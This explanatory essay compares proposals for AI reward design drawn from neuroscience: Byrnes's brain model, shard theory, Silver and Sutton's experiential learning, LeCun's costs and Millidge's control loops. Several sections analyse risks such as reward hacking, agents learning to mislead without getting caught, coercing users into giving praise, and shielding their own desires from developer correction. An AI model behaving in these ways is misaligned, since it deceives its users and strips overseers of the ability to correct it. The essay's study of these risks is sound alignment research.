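Some researchers expect future AI agents to keep learning from reward for as long as they run, as people do. Such an agent might start with little training on human text, so its designers would have to decide from the beginning what it finds rewarding. The human brain is an obvious source of ideas, but researchers disagree about which part to copy.

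### A brain in two parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an account of human motivation in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of what people can do. Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, to a "Learning Subsystem" that learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and gradually become useful with experience. He assigns the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, to a mostly inborn "Steering Subsystem".

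Byrnes compares the inborn part of the brain to tax software, which needs a separate rule for each special case. For example, when the body is short of food, one rule might produce hunger, make eating rewarding and reduce fertility. The inborn part also supplies the reward from which the rest of the brain learns. Byrnes suggests that this reward is why similar learning machinery leads people to seek status and squirrels to bury nuts, though he admits the example is oversimplified.

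The inborn part can't contain a rule about lentil soup, because the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent soup in a particular student's brain. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors connect concepts like soup to the inborn part. While the student thinks about going to the canteen, one predictor forecasts a salty taste and another forecasts a full stomach. Inborn circuits combine these forecasts with current signals, such as hunger, and mark the thought as good or bad. If the thought is marked good, it persists and can guide her actions. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

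On this account, all desires ultimately depend on inborn drives, including the desires people are proudest of. Byrnes argues that when someone goes on hunger strike for freedom, her desire for freedom depends on inborn drives just as her hunger does, and doesn't come from reason alone. He asks why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. If she answers that freedom leads to something else, he can ask why she cares about that. Eventually, something has to feel good or bad to her without a further reason.

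This is a strong argument that learning needs some initial motivation. It doesn't show how much of her love of freedom that motivation explains, since an inborn wish for approval could lead people to very different causes in different societies.

### Curiosity and kindness in one reward function

Byrnes sorts possible drives by whether an AGI would need them.

| Kind of drive | Examples | Would an AGI have it? |
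|---|---|---|
| Needed for general intelligence | Probably curiosity, and perhaps attention to people and language | Yes |
| Other human drives | Compassion, guilt, hunger, fear of spiders | Only if developers work out how the drive operates and choose to include it |
| Drives unlike those of any animal | Increasing a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, unless someone persuades developers otherwise |

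He believes general intelligence doesn't require compassion, partly because some sociopaths are highly competent without it.

Byrnes thinks an agent needs inborn curiosity mainly at the start of its training. Once it knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent, say, a solar cell, it will have learned that looking for information helps, so its designers could probably switch the drive off. Early curiosity also needs some direction. An agent that enjoyed finding any kind of pattern might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. Evidence from newborns suggests that inborn circuits draw babies' attention to faces and speech.

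Byrnes proposes two main drives for social behaviour. One makes other people's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant, at least when those people are friends. The other rewards feeling liked or admired, especially by people who seem important. Both can produce reward from a thought alone. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels the pleasure then. Byrnes suspects that people also give themselves small doses of approval by briefly imagining how they look to others, and guesses that they do this perhaps 10,000 times a day.

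Byrnes uses spiders to explain how a thought can produce reward. Inborn circuits can detect a large spider in view, but they can't directly detect one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider brought a penalty, people would learn that hidden spiders are harmless. He therefore places a learned predictor between the thought and the reward. Visible spiders train the predictor, which then also responds to the thought of a hidden one and causes the inborn circuit to issue a real penalty. Compassion would work similarly. Inborn detectors for faces and voices would train a predictor that also responds to the thought of an absent friend.

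Most rewards in AI research depend only on an agent's actions or on the state of the world. Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist" and argues that they can't teach a powerful agent to be honest. A penalty for lying arrives only when somebody notices the lie, so the agent may learn to lie more carefully. He thinks that rewards also need to depend on what the agent is thinking. This isn't sufficient for safety, because a curiosity reward also depends on the agent's thoughts, and he expects it to make an agent harder to align.

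Byrnes wants a field of reward function design because he thinks researchers have neglected the subject. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He has no finished design, and the social circuits he proposes are hypotheses that need much more data about the brain's wiring. He also says that nobody knows a reward function that would stop a superintelligent reinforcement learner from trying to kill its programmers and users. Even an agent with an accurate copy of human compassion might direct it at the wrong things, caring about other AIs and being indifferent to people.

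### Evidence for the division

Cell maps of the mouse brain provide some support for Byrnes's two parts. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) compare how many neurons and how many neuron types each region has. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have the most types. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learner can grow by repeating the same components, whereas each new inborn rule tends to need new ones.

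They also cite experiments that link particular cells to particular drives. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells can cause thirst, itch or nausea. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame or extreme generosity.

The preprint has not passed peer review. It also isn't independent support, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of two subsystems and for help with the writing. The variety of cells is only indirect evidence about reward. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, needs specialised circuits to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing, but those circuits needn't reward anything. The maps also don't test whether the cortex learns from scratch, since two areas with the same cell types could still start life with different connections.

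The boundary between the parts is less clear than their names suggest. Chen and Macosko place the pallidum in the inborn part, but Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that pallidum neurons in monkeys responded to offers whose meaning the animals had learned. Byrnes can explain this because, in his model, the inborn circuits receive learned predictions. But the more those circuits depend on learning, the harder it is to test whether a region is inborn.

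The division also resembles the triune brain, a discredited theory from the 1960s in which layers for emotion and reason evolved on top of a "reptilian" core. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong and says his account does not depend on it. He notes that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts, and that fruit flies have a region that seems to learn from scratch. He also rejects the idea that reason struggles against instinct, and compares the two parts to gears in one machine.

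### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which similarly assumes that the cortex begins largely blank and learns from crude inborn rewards. The theory focuses on how those rewards shape later decisions. When a toddler happens to grab a carton of juice and drinks from it, the reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the drink. She becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it, and later to go to the kitchen when she remembers that there is juice there. Pope and Turner call such a context-dependent influence on decisions a "shard". An adult has many shards, which compete or cooperate when she makes a plan.

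The toddler's shard steers her toward juice because juice was what she saw and thought about when the reward came. It need not steer her toward reward itself, so an adult who understood her own brain might not want to stimulate its reward circuits directly. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner rejects the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward, an assumption he says misdirected thousands of hours of his own research.

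Byrnes agrees with shard theory that agents tend to want the things that come just before a reward. If pressing a red button triggers reward, he expects an agent to value the button, but not necessarily to want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it. As learning continues, however, he expects a capable agent's desires to fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes, so designers need a very good reward function. On shard theory, early values influence which experiences the agent seeks, and therefore what it learns, so a crude reward could be good enough if the right values form early.

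The standard learning rule allows either outcome. Suppose a child's first visit to a swimming pool is worth −5 because she swallows water, but every later visit would be worth 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value she attaches to swimming falls from 0 to −2.5. If her parents keep taking her, it rises to 0.25 after the second visit, 1.63 after the third and 2.31 after the fourth. If she can refuse to go and does, it stays at −2.5. The disagreement is largely about how often a capable agent will encounter such corrective experiences, and whether it will avoid them.

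Byrnes points out that identical twins raised in different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as identical twins raised together. This suggests that ordinary differences in upbringing have little lasting effect on personality, which fits his account better. But genes influence how people learn as well as what they find rewarding, and a personality test doesn't measure whom someone loves or which causes they support. A better test would follow people whose early surroundings differed sharply but whose later surroundings were similar. Their desires should converge if current rewards keep reshaping them, and remain different if people act to preserve their early values.

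Addiction does not help much in choosing between the two accounts. Many people avoid a drug because they know it would change what they want, and both accounts can explain this, since a person judges the plan to take the drug by her present values, before the drug has changed them. Both can also explain relapse in the places where someone used to take a drug, because an ordinary learned value can depend on the situation, as a context-bound shard does.

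Brain experiments could distinguish Byrnes's account from shard theory more clearly. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting. This supports Byrnes's claim that social behaviour depends on dedicated inborn circuits, although shard theory can count such circuits as sources of crude reward. A stronger test would silence a social reward circuit in adult animals that had already formed bonds. If the bonds slowly weakened, they would seem to depend on continuing reward. If they lasted through a long period of ordinary contact, that would favour shard theory.

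### Rewards from the world and built-in costs

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". Their proposed agents would learn over long periods by acting in the world, and their reward would come from measurable results rather than people's opinions of their answers. A health assistant's reward, for example, might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user would set the goal, a reward function would select and combine the measurements, and the user's feedback would train that function.

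Suppose a student wants to get fitter, and the assistant's reward function gives equal weight to exercise and sleep. The assistant persuades her to run at five in the morning, which raises her exercise score by 6 and lowers her sleep score by 4, for a total of 2. She complains that she is exhausted, and the reward function doubles the weight on sleep. The plan's total falls to 6 − 8 = −2, and the assistant stops recommending it. Her one complaint also changes how the assistant learns from many later measurements. Silver and Sutton suggest that the same process could correct a harmful reward before it did too much damage, though they don't promise perfect alignment.

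In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful future systems may be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make them safe. If the student's feedback affects the reward, a powerful agent could get more reward by threatening her until she praises it. If signs of happiness count, it could find a way to produce those signs without making her happy. Adjusting the weights won't help if every possible setting leads to dangerous behaviour, which Byrnes thinks is true of the reward functions researchers have proposed so far.

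*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay, makes the milder criticism that Silver and Sutton don't explain how the reward function should settle conflicts between signals or use later evidence to revise what the agent learned earlier.

These problems are more serious when the agent has more power over its user. The fitness assistant is correctable because the student can tell that she is tired, and it can't stop her from complaining. Silver and Sutton's method is plausible for that kind of assistant. Byrnes is worried about agents that can hide their mistakes or prevent people from correcting them, and a few years of success with fitness assistants wouldn't show that the method works for those agents.

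Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, published a design in 2022 that relies more on fixed drives. His agent uses a model of the world to predict what its actions will lead to, and looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The cost of a situation $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ are built-in costs, which act like pain or hunger and can't be changed by learning. The terms $TC_j$ come from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future built-in costs. For example, a robot with a half-full battery might have no built-in cost yet, while its critic predicts a large one if it walks away from the only socket. Another part of the system can adjust the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task.

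Fixed costs would stop the agent from gradually redefining what counts as harm, but they wouldn't stop the critic from misjudging an unfamiliar plan or the agent from interfering with its own sensors. Designers would also have to write a cost for hurting people, which is much harder than writing one for an empty battery. Byrnes had earlier criticised LeCun's design for leaving the alignment problem unsolved. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts that future agents will take goals too literally in ways that today's language models mostly don't, because programmers will write the agents' reward functions in code instead of ordinary language.

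### Control loops that change what is rewarded

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (2023), Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, notes that the brain changes its goals easily. Hunger makes an animal look for food and a meal makes it stop, usually without resistance. He takes this as proof that simple control loops can manage the goals of an intelligent learner. Designers could build loops that make a goal less important once the agent has achieved enough, or that make the agent more cautious when it is unsure what people want.

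An ordinary learner can't change goals so quickly, because its values were learned for one particular reward. Millidge proposes learning a separate value for each kind of reward. If the agent follows a fixed policy π, and food and water have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, then

$$V^\pi = w_1V^\pi_1 + w_2V^\pi_2$$

Suppose an animal has learned that the left path is worth 8 in food and 1 in water, and the right path 2 in food and 6 in water. When it is hungry, food has a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, so the left path scores 8.2 and the right path 3.2. When it is thirsty, the weights are reversed and the scores are 2.6 and 6.4, so the animal immediately switches to the right path without relearning anything.

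The formula is limited because it assumes that the policy stays the same. If the left path also leads to a pond that the animal has always ignored on its way to food, the path's value for water doesn't include the pond, so the animal may pass up the nearest drink when it is thirsty. Millidge hopes to combine whole policies through linear reinforcement learning, the framework that Piray and Daw apply to defaults. One reader objected that a driver can't average a left turn and a right turn. An agent could instead choose one at random, but it would need a way to commit to that choice for the whole turn.

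Another reader asked why hunger couldn't be one of the learner's inputs, as it is in many standard models. Millidge replied with an experiment in which animals had learned to dislike very salty water. When researchers first deprived the animals of salt, the animals immediately went after it, although they had never had a chance to learn its value in that state. Either separate values or planning could explain this. Byrnes has a third explanation, in which inborn circuits detect the need for salt and overrule the learned value. The experiment shows how fast animals can change their goals, but not which mechanism they use.

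Millidge says the evidence is speculative that this would work in large AI systems. He acknowledges that people sometimes fight their own control loops, and that many would remove them if doing so let them enjoy a pleasure forever without getting used to it. This weakens the comparison with AI, because an agent may be able to change its own code much more easily than a person can her hypothalamus. Metoyer's agents, which could reset their own needs, show that such access can also ruin ordinary learning.

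### How long should reward keep changing an agent?

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a dilemma in training an agent with an imperfect reward. The longer the reward updates the agent's desires, the more closely they fit the reward's flaws, which leads to reward hacking. Stopping the updates limits this problem, but it also preserves any bad desires the agent has already acquired. The agent would still have to learn facts, so designers would need to freeze its desires while letting its beliefs change.

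Developers might find the agent's concept of human flourishing, mark it as extremely desirable, and prevent later rewards from weakening that desire. The agent could also protect its own desires, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. This would help if its desires were good, but would be dangerous if developers were trying to correct them.

Human compassion may depend on a more selective method. Suppose a man could gain a reward of 3 by cheating a friend, but the thought of the friend's distress brings a penalty of 5. The total is −2, so he doesn't cheat. One day he cheats an absent friend anyway, and sees nobody suffer. If his brain treated this as evidence that cheating is harmless, a learning rate of 0.5 would cut the penalty to 2.5. Cheating an absent friend would then be worth 0.5, and he would start doing it regularly.

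Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by updating its social predictions only when another person is physically present. If $p$ is the predicted penalty and $c$ is the penalty that follows, a simple version of the rule is

$$p \leftarrow p + \alpha\,g\,(c - p)$$

where $g$ is 1 when the brain detects a person and 0 otherwise. The absent friend leaves $g$ at 0, so the penalty stays at 5. This would explain how people can keep caring about those they can't see, but nobody has yet shown that the brain uses such a rule.

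One reader thought Byrnes gave compassion too much credit, and guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep harming distant strangers for small gains if nobody could find out. The reader put more weight on the police and on people's need for each other. Byrnes agreed with all of this. He uses human kindness to show that a reward function can produce kindness, and doesn't claim that it always does.

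Stopping training early might not help, because an agent can learn the wrong lesson first. Byrnes argues that "don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people". The second may even be easier to learn, since people get annoyed as soon as they notice they have been misled.

Freezing a good desire also creates a problem, because new technology will produce cases that the agent's concept of human flourishing doesn't clearly cover. A person can think about a new case and notice how she feels about it. An agent that has the concept but not the feelings behind it couldn't do this, and might extend the concept in ways that horrify people.

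Another reader replied that language models such as Claude already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions, drawing on text and later training. Byrnes considers current language models basically fine, mainly because they imitate people, but he expects imitation to matter less as developers use more reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 fits this concern, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced cheating in a model that had also learned from human text.

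### One reward number or several?

In Byrnes's model, inborn circuits send out hundreds or thousands of teaching signals, for responses such as tears and goosebumps, but a single overall judgement determines whether a thought is kept. LeCun's design adds its costs together, and Silver and Sutton's reward function also produces one number. Some combination of this kind is hard to avoid, because an agent choosing between two plans needs a way to rank them.

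Millidge proposes an agent that learns a separate value for each reward signal and combines the values afterwards, so that it can change its goals without relearning. Separate signals can also help developers see which goal an agent is neglecting.

Having several signals doesn't make an agent safe if it optimises their sum too strongly. Suppose a modest plan from the fitness assistant would score 5 for exercise and 5 for sleep, and an extreme one would score 40 for exercise and −10 for sleep. The extreme plan has the higher sum, 30 against 10. A weak assistant might never find that plan, but a more capable one would. If each score is capped at 5, the extreme plan's total falls to −5 and the modest plan wins with 10. Both rules add the same two measurements, but the cap prevents a huge gain in one from making up for a large loss in the other.

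Such a limit is part of the appeal of homeostatic reward, but it doesn't show the assistant whether the student slept or just left her watch on the pillow. Chen and Macosko suggest alignment may be hard because AI systems lack the many opposing drives that evolution gave animals. Extra drives could restrain one another, but each also gives a capable agent another signal to exploit. Byrnes thinks the parts of human reward that matter most for alignment may be fairly simple.

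### Are people a good model?

The most obvious objection to copying human reward is that people often behave badly. The reader who praised Claude points out that for most of history people lived with slavery without objecting, and that most people today accept the suffering of farm animals. The reader credits much of our moral progress to culture and careful reasoning, and would rather have a being with Claude's morals in charge than a person chosen at random.

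Byrnes replies that people absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because inborn drives make them want to. He also thinks developers could improve on the average person by adjusting the strength of drives such as the desire for status. But he says he wouldn't know how strong to make them without trial and error, and any test would differ from the world the agent later acted in.

An even greater difference is that kind people usually live among others who can criticise and resist them, while an advanced AI might have no equals in power. Byrnes asked a chatbot to name rulers whom absolute power had not corrupted. Its suggestions included Marcus Aurelius and Ashoka, but he says he doesn't know much about any of them.

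The other proposals rely less on human drives being good. Shard theorists can argue that developers need a reward that produces good values early in training, which may look nothing like human reward. Silver and Sutton would rely on users to correct the reward as problems appear, and Millidge on control loops that keep any one goal from becoming too strong. All three assume that someone can recognise bad values or goals before the agent can defend them.

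People also exploit their own rewards. They eat refined sugar, which provides energy but few nutrients, and do crosswords for the pleasure of solving something. But they refuse some shortcuts. Byrnes expects a mathematician would refuse a pill that gave her a false memory of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He thinks she wants to understand something and to have people admire her, and the pill provides neither. Some mathematicians might still accept a secret copy of the proof and take the credit.

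A reader doubted that an agent's own reinforcement learning could explain such refusals, because a slightly smarter agent might notice the wire behind the red button, and an even smarter one might notice the reward circuit itself. Byrnes answered that nobody becomes addicted to a drug just by understanding how it works. Before the agent cuts into the wire, it judges the plan by its existing values, and it may see the act as destroying something it cares about. But if it ever does cut into the wire, by accident or out of curiosity, the reward that follows will teach it to want to do so again.
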